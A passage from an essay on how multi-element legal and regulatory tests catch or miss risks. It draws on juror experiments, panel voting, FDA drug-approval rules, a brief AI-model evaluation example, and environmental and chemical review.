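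Schwartz and Sober argue that the other 40% must belong to explanations that neither side presented, and that if most of those favour the defendant, the verdict is probably wrong. They also point out that a defendant can win without offering any explanation. For example, if a patient blames a stroke on a cholesterol drug, the manufacturer can attack the methods of the patient's experts and say that nobody knows what caused the stroke, and the jury can agree.

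In disputes about new risks, a developer often may be unable to say what else caused an injury, but can usually say that the cause is unknown. If "unknown" counts as an explanation, it covers every alternative to the plaintiff's explanation, so the plaintiff again needs a probability above 50%. If it does not count, a plaintiff with a weak explanation can win because there is no other explanation to compare it with. Allen and Pardo have moved towards letting jurors consider explanations they think of themselves. This makes their theory describe trials more accurately, but also makes it less distinct from the theory it was meant to replace.

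The jury instructions partly support the view that jurors decide by comparing the two sides' cases. Of the 47 sets of civil instructions, 17 tell jurors to compare the strength of the cases, 21 state a threshold such as "more likely true than not true", and the rest are unclear. No set of criminal instructions defines proof beyond a reasonable doubt as a comparison.

In Edward Cheng's version of the comparison, the plaintiff wins if the plaintiff's story is more probable than the defendant's. Suppose a claim has three independent elements, each with a 60% probability of being true. The probability that all three are true, as the plaintiff says, is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6%. The claim can be false in seven ways, and the most probable are the three in which exactly one element fails, at 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 14.4% each. The plaintiff's story is 1.5 times as probable as any of these.

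The verdict then depends on how detailed the defendant's story has to be. A defendant who denies causation and takes no position on the other elements has a story that is 40% likely, more than the plaintiff's 21.6%. The plaintiff wins only if every rival story has to specify all three elements. When the elements are independent, comparing such detailed stories always gives the same verdict as judging the elements one at a time, so it is just as lenient.

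### What people do

Most of this literature relies on assumptions about jurors. Irvine's behavioural science dissertation at the University of Chicago, *Paradoxes and Probabilities* (2024), tested those assumptions in four online experiments. Each concerned a buyer who sued for fraud after finding an expensive fault in a house that the seller had described as being in excellent condition.

In the first experiment, 766 people read the details of the dispute. Some had to decide whether the buyer had proved two elements, and others had to decide on four. The first group put the buyer's whole case at 66% on average, and the second put it at 68%. The shares who found for the buyer were 75% and 74%. The participants were paying attention, because their average rose from 53% to 82% when Irvine gave them a version with stronger evidence. But everyone at a given strength of evidence read the same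 story, whichever elements they had to judge. Many may have judged the seller's conduct as a whole and hardly used the list of elements. That would fit Allen and Pardo's account better than any theory in which jurors build up a verdict from its parts.

In the third experiment, Irvine removed the story and gave 251 people 12 versions of the case, each with two elements and a stated probability for each element. Irvine told them that the elements were independent, then worked out which rule came closest to each person's answers. By that measure, 139 people (55%) averaged the two probabilities, 21 (8%) multiplied them, and 20 (8%) used the lower one, which matches Clermont's rule. Another 45 followed no clear rule. A short lesson and quiz on probability beforehand increased the share who multiplied from 4% to 12%.

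The fourth experiment, with 399 people, replaced the numbers with phrases such as "somewhat likely". One group of 124 had to turn the phrases into numbers as they went along. In that group, 60% averaged and 5% multiplied.

Irvine paid particular attention to cases where both elements were above 50% but their product was not, such as 60% and 70%. The third experiment contained four of these. Of the participants, 68% found for the buyer in all four, and only 9% found for the seller in all four. In such cases averaging and judging by element give the same result. They part when one element is strong and the other is below 50%, because the strong element can then make up for the weak one. The difference is easy to see with three independent elements:

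| Rule for passing the test | Elements at 60%, 60%, 60% | Elements at 90%, 90%, 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Each element is above 50% | Passes | Fails |
| The whole claim is above 50% | Fails (22%) | Fails (32%) |
| The weakest element is above 50% | Passes (60%) | Fails (40%) |
| The claim beats every equally detailed rival | Passes (22% to 14%) | Fails (32% to 49%) |
| The average is above 50% | Passes (60%) | Passes (73%) |

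Participants seem to have used averages for their verdicts as well as their estimates. In the third experiment, their verdicts were consistent with their own estimates of the overall probability in an average of 11.2 of the 12 cases, but with the rule that each element must be proved in only 9.1. Some American courts openly let a strong factor offset a weak one when deciding whether to grant an injunction. Irvine's participants did much the same, even though their instructions required proof of each element.

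The second experiment tested whether the wording of the instructions matters. Among participants told that they had to find for the buyer if every element was proved, 57% found for the buyer, compared with 54% of those whose instructions left this open. With only 93 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, so it is weak evidence that careful drafting doesn't help.

These results are strong evidence against one version of the claim that conjunctive tests undercount. If people who see all the evidence average it, a fifth or sixth element of middling strength does not weaken a case, and a strong element can even make a case succeed when it should have failed. Legal training may not change this much. Irvine describes a 1978 experiment by Goldsmith in which Norwegian law students also gave combinations of facts higher probabilities than multiplication would give, and some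 of the students did so by averaging.

Still, the participants in Irvine's experiments didn't discuss the case with other jurors and had nothing at stake. A lawyer deciding whether an employer has to report its own failure may be looking for a reason not to report, and under a conjunctive test, one weak element is enough to justify that decision.

### When losses do compound

Averaging protects a real case only if the same people see the evidence on every element. In the hospital example, near-conclusive proof of each of the four elements turns up independently in 80% of real cases. Suppose an element looks 95% likely with such proof and 20% likely without it. A team that reviews the whole file and averages will pass any case with proof of at least two elements, since two at 95% and two at 20% average 57.5%. It will therefore catch 97% of real cases.

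Four offices could instead divide the work. The hospital's safety manager decides whether the AI system caused the event and forwards only the cases where it probably did. A doctor then decides whether there was an injury, a second doctor whether it was serious, and the developer's engineers whether the fault could recur. Each office sees only the evidence on its own element and closes the case if that evidence is too weak. Strong proof of a serious injury can no longer help a case with weak proof of causation, because the safety manager has already dropped it. Together, the four offices catch 41%.

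The single team's high detection rate comes with many false alarms. In the cases described earlier, where a patient was badly hurt but the AI system had nothing to do with it, the team would wrongly flag 70%, because proof of the injury and its seriousness raises the average enough to trigger a flag. The four offices would flag fewer than 1% of the same cases. An agency that reads every file as a whole is in effect requiring any two elements instead of all four, perhaps without noticing.

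Missed cases can also add up when a test has only one element. If three reviewers in turn must agree that an incident was serious, and each recognises 80% of serious incidents independently of the others, all three will recognise only about 51% of them. Reviewers who work from the same file will tend to miss the same incidents, so fewer will be lost overall.

In a split trial, a jury decides one issue before it hears evidence on the next. Irwin Horowitz and Kenneth Bordens (1990) ran a mock trial of a toxic-injury claim and found that plaintiffs won less often when the issues were separated than when the jury heard everything together, although those who did win tended to receive more. A jury that decides causation alone hears less about how badly the plaintiffs were hurt or how the company behaved. It may overlook valid claims as a result, or it may avoid being swayed by sympathy. We can't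 tell from the experiment which happened, because a mock trial has no true answer to check the verdicts against.

Dividing only the verdict form seems to matter less. In a six-hour mock trial by Wiggins and Breckler (1990), which Irvine also describes, all the jurors saw the whole trial, but some answered questions on separate elements before giving a verdict and others gave only a general verdict. There was no detectable difference in who won, though the separate questions led to higher damages. One experiment of each kind is limited evidence, but together they suggest that a drafter should worry more about who sees which evidence than about the layout of the verdict form.

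### Voting on elements or on the outcome

A panel has one more choice to make. Suppose three judges must decide whether a developer broke a duty to report that applies only if the system caused an injury and the fault could recur.

| | Did the system cause the injury? | Could the fault recur? | Did the duty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
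| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the judges vote on each element, the developer loses two to one on both, but if they vote on the outcome, the developer wins two to one. Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, who study how courts reach collective decisions, called this the doctrinal paradox. It does not depend on probability, and would arise even if all three judges were certain of their views.

The choice between the two methods has a large effect on detection. Suppose each of three judges recognises each element in 80% of real cases, independently of the other judges and the other elements. A majority then recognises any one element in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 90% of cases. With four elements, a panel that votes on each element catches 64% of real cases. If the judges vote on the outcome instead, each judge supports only 41% of real cases, and a majority supports 37%. Majority voting makes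 the panel more accurate than a single judge on each element, because each judge is usually right about it, but slightly less accurate on the outcome, because each judge is usually wrong.

Voting by element also produces more false alarms. If a harmless case lacks one of the four elements, and each judge wrongly finds that element 10% of the time, the panel flags 2% of such cases when it votes by element and 0.8% when it votes on the outcome. Both figures are small compared with the difference in detection, but an agency with thousands of harmless cases would notice them. Real judges hear the same witnesses and make some of the same mistakes, so the gap between the two methods will usually be narrower than in this example.

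If the panel has to be unanimous, the two methods give the same result, because every judge must accept every element. With independent judges, that happens in about 7% (0.8¹²) of real cases. Levmore defends the leniency of judging by element by arguing, in Schwartz and Sober's summary, that a plaintiff has to persuade several jurors of the same set of facts, and that this extra burden makes up for not having to prove the whole claim. This defence works for juries but not for a single compliance officer, who needs nobody's agreement.

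### Why the law uses elements at all

Lawyers have good reasons to keep separate elements, despite the trouble they cause, rather than ask a single question such as whether an incident was dangerous enough to report. A list of elements gives people notice of what the law requires. A developer that knows it must report serious injuries caused by its system can decide in advance which records to keep and whom to call. Under the single question, it might not learn what "dangerous enough" meant until the regulator fined it.

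Elements also make decisions easier to review. If an agency has to make a finding on causation, a court can check that finding against the evidence and send the case back if no evidence supports it. The court has much less to check if the agency concludes only that the incident was reportable.

Required elements also limit discretion, because an official who is appalled by an injury or dislikes a company still has to find evidence that the company's system was responsible. Irvine's results make this protection look more valuable, since averaging the elements would let outrage over the injury substitute for proof of its cause.

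None of these reasons requires every element to pass a separate threshold. An agency could publish a finding on each element, with the evidence for it, and then decide on the case as a whole. Developers would still know which elements mattered, and a court could still see where the evidence was weak.

A drafter who wants every element to be indispensable will have to do more than list them. In the fourth experiment, 261 participants judged both elements immediately before giving a verdict. On average, their verdicts were consistent with their own findings in only 9.7 of the 12 cases. California's verdict form addresses this with an instruction that jurors who answer no to any question should stop there and sign.

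## Checking who must satisfy the test: drug approval

In the United States, a drug must be shown to meet every element of the approval test before it can be sold, so doubt about any element keeps it off the market. Statisticians have worked out the test's error rates in detail.

Because the drug approval test is used to find drugs that work, a miss here means that patients can't get a working drug, and a false alarm (or false positive) means that they can get a useless one.

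### The two-trial rule

Since 1962, American law has required "substantial evidence" that a drug works before the FDA may approve it. The statute defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and the FDA usually took the plural to mean at least two trials, each convincing on its own. In 1997 Congress allowed the agency to accept instead one trial together with "confirmatory evidence", such as results from trials of the same drug in a closely related disease. The company must also show that the drug is safe for its intended use and that the benefits outweigh the risks.

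A trial's *p-value* is the chance that a useless drug would do at least as well as the tested drug did. A trial usually succeeds if its one-sided p-value is at most 2.5%. A useless drug would succeed in two independent trials only 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.0625% of the time, or once in 1,600.

Requiring both trials to succeed also keeps out some drugs that work. If each trial has 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a working drug), both succeed 64% of the time. A company that wants an 80% chance that both succeed needs about 89% power (√0.8) in each. That increase in power requires about 31% more patients per trial by the standard sample size formula, which *Equal Marginal Power for Co-Primary Endpoints* (Bond, 2026) also uses.

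Whether the second trial is worthwhile depends on how many candidate drugs work. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 candidates if every trial has 80% power.

| Share of candidates that work | Working drugs approved after one trial | Useless drugs approved after one trial | Working drugs approved after two trials | Useless drugs approved after two trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 12.5 | 320 | 0.3 |
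| 10% | 80 | 22.5 | 64 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 8 | 24.8 | 6.4 | 0.6 |

When half the candidate drugs work, requiring a second trial keeps out about 12 ineffective drugs but also rejects 80 effective ones. When only 1% work, it keeps out 24 ineffective drugs and rejects one or two effective ones. Without the second trial, three-quarters of the drugs approved in the 1% case would be ineffective.

The bottom row is the most likely to describe a truly unfamiliar kind of drug. In its draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA warns that the 2.5% level may be too lenient for a single trial when scientists don't understand the disease or how the drug acts on it. For a drug from a familiar class, by contrast, trials of related approved drugs can provide additional support. Novelty therefore makes both release tests and trigger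 tests harder to pass.

The figure of 0.0625% can understate the risk of a mistaken approval under the two-trial rule. Held (2023), in *Beyond the Two-Trials Rule*, points out that it applies only to a drug that does nothing in either trial. If the drug works in the patients of one trial but not in those of the other, the chance of a mistaken approval can approach 2.5%. The figure also holds only if both trials are sound. The FDA prefers two trials of different design to two identical ones, because an unnoticed flaw is less likely to affect both.

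### When every outcome must improve

The same multiplication can happen within one trial. An *endpoint* is an outcome that a trial measures, such as survival or a score on a memory test. Endpoints are *co-primary* if the trial succeeds only when the drug improves all of them. Trials of Alzheimer's treatments typically have two, one for thinking and one for daily life, because a better memory score may mean little to someone who still can't get dressed. According to *Blinded versus unblinded estimation of a correlation coefficient*, regulators also ask for more than one endpoint in conditions including migraine, depression and multiple sclerosis.

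Testing several outcomes normally calls for a stricter threshold. If a drug could pass by succeeding on any one of ten independent endpoints, each with a 2.5% false-positive rate, 1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 22% of useless drugs would pass. Co-primary endpoints need no such correction, because a drug must succeed on all of them.

Statisticians call this procedure an *intersection-union test*. The company has to disprove the hypothesis that the drug fails to improve thinking, daily life, or both. This hypothesis is a union of ways to fail, so the company disproves it only if every test succeeds. In the worst case, the drug helps thinking so much that the first test always succeeds, but it has no effect on daily life. It then passes only when the second test errs, which happens 2.5% of the time. Any other drug that lacks at least one of the effects has the same chance of passing or a smaller one, so the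 false-positive rate never exceeds 2.5%, however many endpoints the trial has.

The drawback is lower power. *Power and sample size for clinical trials when efficacy is required* (2005), which applied the method to Alzheimer's trials, found that the whole test can have no more power than its weakest part. It usually has less. For example, two independent endpoints with 80% power each give a combined power of 64%, the same as two trials.

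Trial designers often calculate how many patients each endpoint would need alone, then recruit the larger number. According to the 2005 paper, this is often too few, especially when the expected effects are similar in size. *Oral Tau Aggregation Inhibitor for Alzheimer's Disease* describes such a trial, with about 450 participants. Its planners hoped for an improvement of 0.40 standard deviations on daily activities and 0.44 on thinking, and wanted at least 90% power on each. If each endpoint had exactly 90% power and the two were independent, the chance of success on both would be 81%.

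Correlation between the endpoints reduces the loss of power, because patients who improve on one tend to improve on the other. *Power analysis for cluster randomized trials with continuous coprimary endpoints* proves that, other things being equal, a higher correlation between endpoints raises the power of an intersection-union test. For two endpoints with 80% power each, a correlation of 0.5 between the scores raises the joint power from 64% to about 69%.

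Alzheimer's trials get little of this help. Hendrix, Mallinckrodt and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sequential Global Statistical Tests* that the patient takes the thinking test, a relative or friend fills in the questionnaire on daily life, and a clinician judges overall condition in an interview. Because the scores come from three observers and the disease varies from day to day, they agree only weakly. The correlations are higher in heart disease, where the measurements are more objective. Bond adds that designers may have hardly any evidence about the correlation when they choose the size of the trial.

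Trial designers can also structure the test differently for the same disease. *Rationale for the selection of dual primary endpoints in prevention studies* describes trials in people who had a genetic risk of Alzheimer's but no symptoms yet. These trials would have succeeded if the drug either delayed diagnosis or slowed decline on a cognitive test. The designers had to correct for having two chances to succeed, and both the FDA and its European counterpart accepted the plan.

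### Is requiring every outcome too strict?

The FDA acknowledges in its summary of *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* that co-primary endpoints let fewer useless drugs pass but may also cause trials to miss more of the drugs that work. In their *Comment on "Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials"*, the economists Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich (2022) argued that the agency had struck this balance badly. They observed that if two independent endpoints must both succeed at the 2.5% level, a drug that does nothing has a 0.0625% chance of approval, one-fortieth of the 2.5% the agency accepts for a single endpoint. Testing each endpoint at 15.8% would bring the overall rate back to 2.5%, since 0.158 × 0.158 ≈ 0.025.

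In a trial with 80% power on each endpoint at the usual significance level, the looser threshold would raise the chance of approving a drug that works on both endpoints from 64% to about 93%.

The FDA had already rejected this idea, saying it would weaken the evidence about each separate outcome. Under it, a drug that worked very well on thinking but did nothing for daily life could pass up to 15.8% of the time, compared with 2.5% now. Niehaus and colleagues accept that the stricter threshold is right if the aim is to be sure of each effect, and that 15.8% would be wrong for endpoints that are not independent.

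The dispute is about which approvals count as mistakes. If patients need both effects, approving a drug with only one is a mistake, and the FDA is right to test for each effect strictly. If the second endpoint is there mainly to confirm that the drug does something, the economists have the better argument. A drafter can sort the elements of a legal test the same way. Some elements define what the law is about, while others only make a finding more credible. Loosening the threshold for the second group does much less harm.

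### Pooling two trials

Repeated trials of the same drug mostly belong in that second group, and Held proposes judging them by the combined strength of their evidence. The simplest method, devised by the statistician Eugene Edgington, is to add the two trials' p-values and approve the drug if the sum is at most 0.035.

That number comes from a simple piece of geometry. If a drug does nothing, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the results of two trials are like a random point in a square with sides of length 1. The two-trial rule approves points in a small square in one corner, with sides of 0.025 and an area of 0.000625. Edgington's rule approves points in a triangle in the same corner. If the sum may be at most *b*, the triangle's area is *b*²/2, and

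*b*²/2 = 0.025², so *b* = 0.025 × √2 ≈ 0.035

The two rules therefore approve ineffective drugs at the same rate, but some results pass one rule and fail the other. The table also includes Fisher's method, which multiplies the p-values and uses a threshold that gives the same error rate.

| p-values of the two trials | Two-trial rule | Edgington's sum | Fisher's product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.030 | Fails | Passes | Passes |
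| 0.020 and 0.020 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 0.00001 and 0.5 | Fails | Fails | Passes |

In the first row, one excellent trial makes up for another that narrowly misses. In the last row, a drug passes under Fisher's method because of one extremely strong trial, even though the other found nothing. Held considers this unacceptable, because the purpose of a second trial is to find out whether the first trial's result can be repeated. Under Edgington's rule, a drug fails if either trial has a p-value above 0.035.

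In Held's simulations, when each trial has 90% power, the two-trial rule approves 81% of working drugs, Edgington's method 84% and Held's own method 87%. Held's method, from *The harmonic mean χ² test to substantiate scientific findings* (2019), allows either p-value to be as high as 0.065 if the other is small enough. Both alternatives also wrongly approve more drugs that work in only one of the trials. When that trial has 90% power, the two-trial rule approves 2.2% of such drugs, Edgington's method 3.0% and Held's 3.8%.

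The choice matters more with three trials. If a company must succeed in each one, at a significance level that keeps the overall error rate at 0.0625%, 73% of effective drugs pass. If the p-values are added instead, and the sum can be no more than 0.16, 81% pass.

Pooling two trials brings modest gains but has few drawbacks, and its main value is the limit it places on the weaker trial. Irvine's participants mostly averaged, without such a limit. Regulators already make some allowance of this kind informally. Held cites a review of 210 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2018 and 2021. Of these, 21 had missed an endpoint in a pivotal trial (one of the main trials behind the application). The usual justification was that another endpoint had succeeded.

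### The change to one trial

The FDA relaxed the rule differently. In February 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and Vinay Prasad, who headed its centre for vaccines and other biological products, announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, concede that a second trial cuts false positives from 250 in 10,000 to about 6. But they argue that this matters most when companies test inert substances, and that developers now usually know a good deal about how a drug works before a large trial begins. They add that a badly designed trial can mislead however often it is repeated, and that a single pivotal trial may cost between $30 million and $150 million.

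The first argument is sound under some assumptions. In the earlier table, a second trial does much more harm than good if half of all candidate drugs work and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. But Prasad and Makary don't estimate what share of candidates work. They also keep the right to demand a second trial when a drug's mechanism is vague or the first trial has some weakness, and in the table a second trial does more good than harm in those cases. Their point about bad design is weaker, because two trials with different designs can expose a flaw that would go unnoticed with only one.

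The change was smaller than it sounded. WTOP reported that about 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs over the previous five years had won approval with a single study, often for rare or fatal diseases. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that approvals since 2017 had most commonly relied on one study, and worried about the strength of the evidence. Janet Woodcock, a former head of the FDA's drug centre, expected the new policy mainly to affect drugs for common diseases.

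Much of the criticism concerned how the FDA made the decision. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, complained in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) that "two guys wrote a two-page editorial" and changed the whole review process. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, thought the factors in the editorial were reasonable but wanted far more detail. Richard Pazdur, who had briefly run the drug centre, said that the policy and the way the agency announced it were among his reasons for leaving.

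The draft guidance, issued in June 2026, gives more detail on two main ways for a company to succeed with one trial. It can combine an ordinary trial with strong confirmatory evidence, generally from trials of related drugs or in related diseases. Or it can run a "highly persuasive" trial, for which early research may be enough confirmation. The FDA expects such a trial to have, among other things, a representative group of patients, a clinically meaningful main endpoint, support from secondary endpoints, consistent results across subgroups and very little missing data. If reviewers treated each expectation as a separate requirement, the single trial could be harder to pass than the two it replaced. The agency avoids this by saying that such trials will "typically" have these features and by weighing the evidence together.

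Lawyers at Arnold & Porter write in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) that the draft could also shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial. The company would still have to prove that its drug works, but if it was unclear whether one trial was enough, the company would now get the benefit of the doubt.

Makary resigned in May 2026. BioCentury's *FDA uses informal channel to disavow Makary's informal policy pronouncements* (2026) reported that in July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, promised in a letter to a member of Congress to stop announcing policy through informal channels. By then the one-trial default was already in the draft guidance. Comments on the draft closed on 22 September. It binds neither the agency nor companies, and the statute still allows approval by either route. Diamantas's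 resignation took effect on 4 December. Sara Brenner is the next acting commissioner, according to Bascom and Cooper's *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (2026).

### The same requirement in an AI rule

Suppose two evaluations each test whether an AI model could help someone break into a power grid's control systems. Each flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, independently of the other. A legislator could require both results in two ways.

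| Rule | Dangerous models stopped | Harmless models stopped |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator may block a model only if both evaluations find it dangerous | 64% | 1% |
| The developer may release a model only if both evaluations find it safe | 96% | 19% |

Both rules use the same evaluations, and each requires all of its conditions to be met. The second rule allows a model's release only if both evaluations indicate that it is safe, so a sign of danger in either one stops the release. A dangerous model is therefore released only if both evaluations miss the danger, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time.

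Before criticising a test for having too many elements, a drafter should therefore ask who has to satisfy it. A reporting duty with fewer elements will catch more real incidents, but removing an element from the test for a licence will let more dangerous products onto the market. The answer can also differ within one statute. Suppose a developer must report an incident unless it can show that the harm was minor and that it has fixed the fault. The regulator has to satisfy the main test and the developer has to satisfy the exception, so adding a requirement to the exception makes the duty broader.

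Even a strict release test protects people only from the dangers it checks for. The FDA warns that a trial large enough to prove that a drug works may still be too small or too short to show that it is safe. Likewise, two successful evaluations of a model's hacking ability would not show whether it gives dangerous medical advice.

The party that has to satisfy the test has a reason to pay for the evidence. Drug companies spend tens of millions of dollars on a trial because they can't sell the drug without it. A developer that has to report only proven dangers doesn't have that reason to look for evidence of danger, and may be better off not having it.

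## Checking what each element asks of a new hazard: environmental review and chemicals

Nobody can pay for evidence that does not exist yet. Some elements ask for facts that a laboratory or a contract can supply before a hazard has hurt anyone. Others in effect ask for a history, which a novel risk lacks. A drafter can tell them apart by asking three questions about each element:

1. What fact does it require?
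2. What kinds of evidence for that fact would the decision-maker accept?
3. Could any of that evidence exist on the day before the first injury?

If the third answer is no, the test won't catch any new risk until somebody gets hurt, however easy the other elements are to prove. If the evidence could exist but would usually be thin for several elements, the test can miss more new risks with each of those elements.

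American environmental review and chemical regulation are good places to practise, because both have to deal with hazards that nobody has met before.

### The trigger for an impact statement

The National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of projects they build, fund or approve. If the effects may be serious enough, the agency must write a full *environmental impact statement*, but the Act does not tell it what to decide afterwards. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, a 1989 case about a ski resort, the Supreme Court remarked that the Forest Service could have approved the resort even at the loss of the entire mule deer herd, provided it had followed the Act's procedures. If the test for requiring a full statement misses a risk, the project goes ahead without that study.

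Until 2023 the Act required a statement for "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". Regulators and courts added that the effects must be reasonably foreseeable and have a "reasonably close causal relationship" to the project. In 2023 Congress wrote reasonable foreseeability into the Act.

Suppose a federal agency wants to fund the first outdoor release of an engineered microbe that digests plastic waste.

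| Element | Evidence that would meet it | What the microbe's critics could offer |
|---|---|---|
| Major federal action | Grant papers, budget, permits | All of it, on the first day |
| Significant effect | Likely harm to health, water or wildlife, and its scale | Laboratory results, but no field data |
| Reasonable foreseeability | A mechanism that experts accept | Good theory for some harms, guesswork for others |
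| Close causal link | A path from this project to the harm | A clear path near the site, a weak one if the harm comes through later users |

A hazard's novelty does not affect the first element, which depends on paperwork. It makes the other three harder to satisfy, but significance and foreseeability would rest largely on the same laboratory studies, so a drafter who treated them as independent would overestimate how much novelty weakens the test.

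The old regulations made it somewhat easier for the critics to show significance. The Council on Environmental Quality (1986), the White House office that oversaw the Act, explained that officials judging significance had to consider whether the possible effects were "highly uncertain or involve unique or unknown risks". Uncertainty about the effects therefore counted towards finding them significant, but it was only one factor among many and could not by itself force an agency to write a statement.

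Congress took a different approach to unknown effects in 2023. An agency that does not know whether an effect is significant now generally writes an environmental assessment, a shorter study. That is a sensible middle course, but the agency need not do new research unless it is essential to choosing between the options and its cost and timing are reasonable. The agency might therefore write a short study of the microbe that records how little is known about it.

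### Catastrophes of low probability

Critics might fear that the microbe will spread and eat the insulation off buried cables. Nobody can put a probability on that. A 1978 federal regulation, 40 CFR 1502.22, covered such cases. If the missing information was essential to the choice and the cost of getting it was not exorbitant, the agency had to get it. If it could not, it had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it then decided to proceed, it had to include a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was.

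The worst-case rule was hard to apply because a worst case has no natural limit. In a passage quoted in *Robertson*, the Council reported the complaint that "one can always conjure up a worse 'worst case'" by adding one more variable. Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, told the Council that no one knew how to do such an analysis. In 1983 the Council had suggested a minimum probability below which the rule would not apply, but it dropped the idea after some commenters objected that it would weaken the study of unlikely disasters. Their objection had merit, because a minimum probability cannot be applied to a hazard so new that nobody can estimate its probability.

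The Council replaced the worst-case analysis in 1986. An agency that could not get the information now had to take four steps:

1. State that the information was missing.
2. Explain why it mattered.
3. Summarise the credible scientific evidence.
4. Evaluate the effects with theories or methods that scientists generally accept.

The new rule also defined "reasonably foreseeable" to include catastrophic effects with a low probability. The analysis of these effects had to rest on credible scientific evidence, avoid pure conjecture and stay within the "rule of reason", a common-sense limit that courts place on what agencies must study. These three requirements overlap, so one good study could satisfy them all. The Council described credible evidence as one component of the rule of reason, and an analysis backed by credible evidence is not pure conjecture.

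The 1986 rule suited novel risks in two ways. It counted accepted theory as evidence, so agencies did not have to wait for an accident, and it made a lack of information enough to trigger the duty to analyze. One commenter wanted scientific credibility to be the trigger, but the Council refused, replying that credibility was a standard for the analysis itself. Agencies also had to report responsible minority opinions, and they did not have to state a probability.

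The rule on catastrophes was weak because it applied only when an agency was already preparing an impact statement. If the agency decided that the microbe would have no significant effect, it wrote no statement and never reached the rule. A drafter who wants to protect against unlikely disasters should put such a clause in the definition of what triggers an impact statement.

*Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989) describes how the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, kept ordering worst-case analyses after the Council had stopped requiring them, reasoning that the Act itself required them. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Robertson*, finding that earlier judges had required agencies to describe uncertain effects but had not prescribed this method, and that the Council had good reason to change its rule.

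*Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council and the New "Worst Case Analysis" Regulation* notes the irony that, five weeks before the decision, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* had spilled over ten million gallons of oil off Alaska and overwhelmed the efforts to contain it. The spill shows why agencies should study unlikely disasters, but it is a weak argument for the worst-case rule in particular. Tankers had run aground before, so an agency could have studied such a spill under the 1986 rule too. The two rules differ most for a hazard that someone can imagine but no accepted theory yet supports.

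### Foreseeable but too remote

The causal element became more important with the Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A group of Utah counties wanted to build an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. In an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, the federal railway board studied the line's own effects on wetlands, wildlife and air, but did not fully analyse the extra drilling in Utah or the extra refining on the Gulf Coast. An appeals court held that these effects were reasonably foreseeable and threw out the board's approval of the railway.

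The justices reversed that decision 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*. Justice Kavanaugh accepted that the drilling might be foreseeable but wrote that this was not enough, because a separate project breaks the causal chain. He also wrote that an agency need not study the effects of projects it has no power to regulate. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standard of review, modified it or announced a new one.

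The railway's critics lost because the oil drilling lay outside the project. Drilling is a familiar hazard with a long record, and a better forecast of it would not have helped them. This kind of scope exclusion could still leave out much of the harm from new technologies, because the first project is often small and the harm comes from what other people do with the result. If cities later adopted the microbe for their own rubbish dumps, the agency that funded the first release could call those separate projects. A rule on AI models with the same element might exclude most of what a developer's customers do.

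The opinion also requires courts to defer to an agency's judgement about which effects are likely and whether they are "significant". That agency often wants the project to go ahead, much as a developer often decides whether its own incident is reportable. An agency that finds in good faith that the evidence is too weak will now rarely have to defend that finding to a sceptical judge.

The Supreme Court had a serious reason to defer to agencies. Opponents of all kinds of construction, including wind and solar farms, had used the Act to delay projects. Agencies afraid of being sued wrote longer and longer statements, which took more and more time to finish. The railway board approved the Utah line in December 2021, but construction had not begun three and a half years later. Congress had already responded to the same complaint in 2023 by limiting most statements to 150 pages and two years.

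### What remains of the catastrophe rule

FindLaw's *Incomplete or unavailable information* (2025) shows that the rule on unlikely catastrophes was still in the federal code in January 2025, renumbered as 40 CFR 1502.21(d). The Council removed it in April 2025, along with the rest of its regulations, and made the removal final on 8 January 2026. Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) traces the removal to a 2024 appeals court decision, *Marin Audubon Society v. FAA*, which held that the Council had no authority to issue binding regulations, and to an order from President Trump in January 2025.

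Each agency's own procedures are now the main framework for environmental review, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An agency may keep or omit a clause on unlikely catastrophes. The Council still issues guidance, but it is not binding, and the September 2025 version repeats that agencies need not study separate projects, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026).

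The Act remains, as do court decisions older than the regulations. In a 1973 case about nuclear power, an appeals court held that an agency "need not foresee the unforeseeable" but cannot avoid writing a statement merely because it would involve some forecasting. That duty never depended on the Council, but it is vaguer than the 1986 rule, and courts must now defer much more to agencies when enforcing it.

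### Evidence before testing

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could order a company to test a chemical only after finding that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. The EPA also had to find either that the chemical "may present an unreasonable risk" or that it was made in large quantities and reached people or the environment on a large scale.

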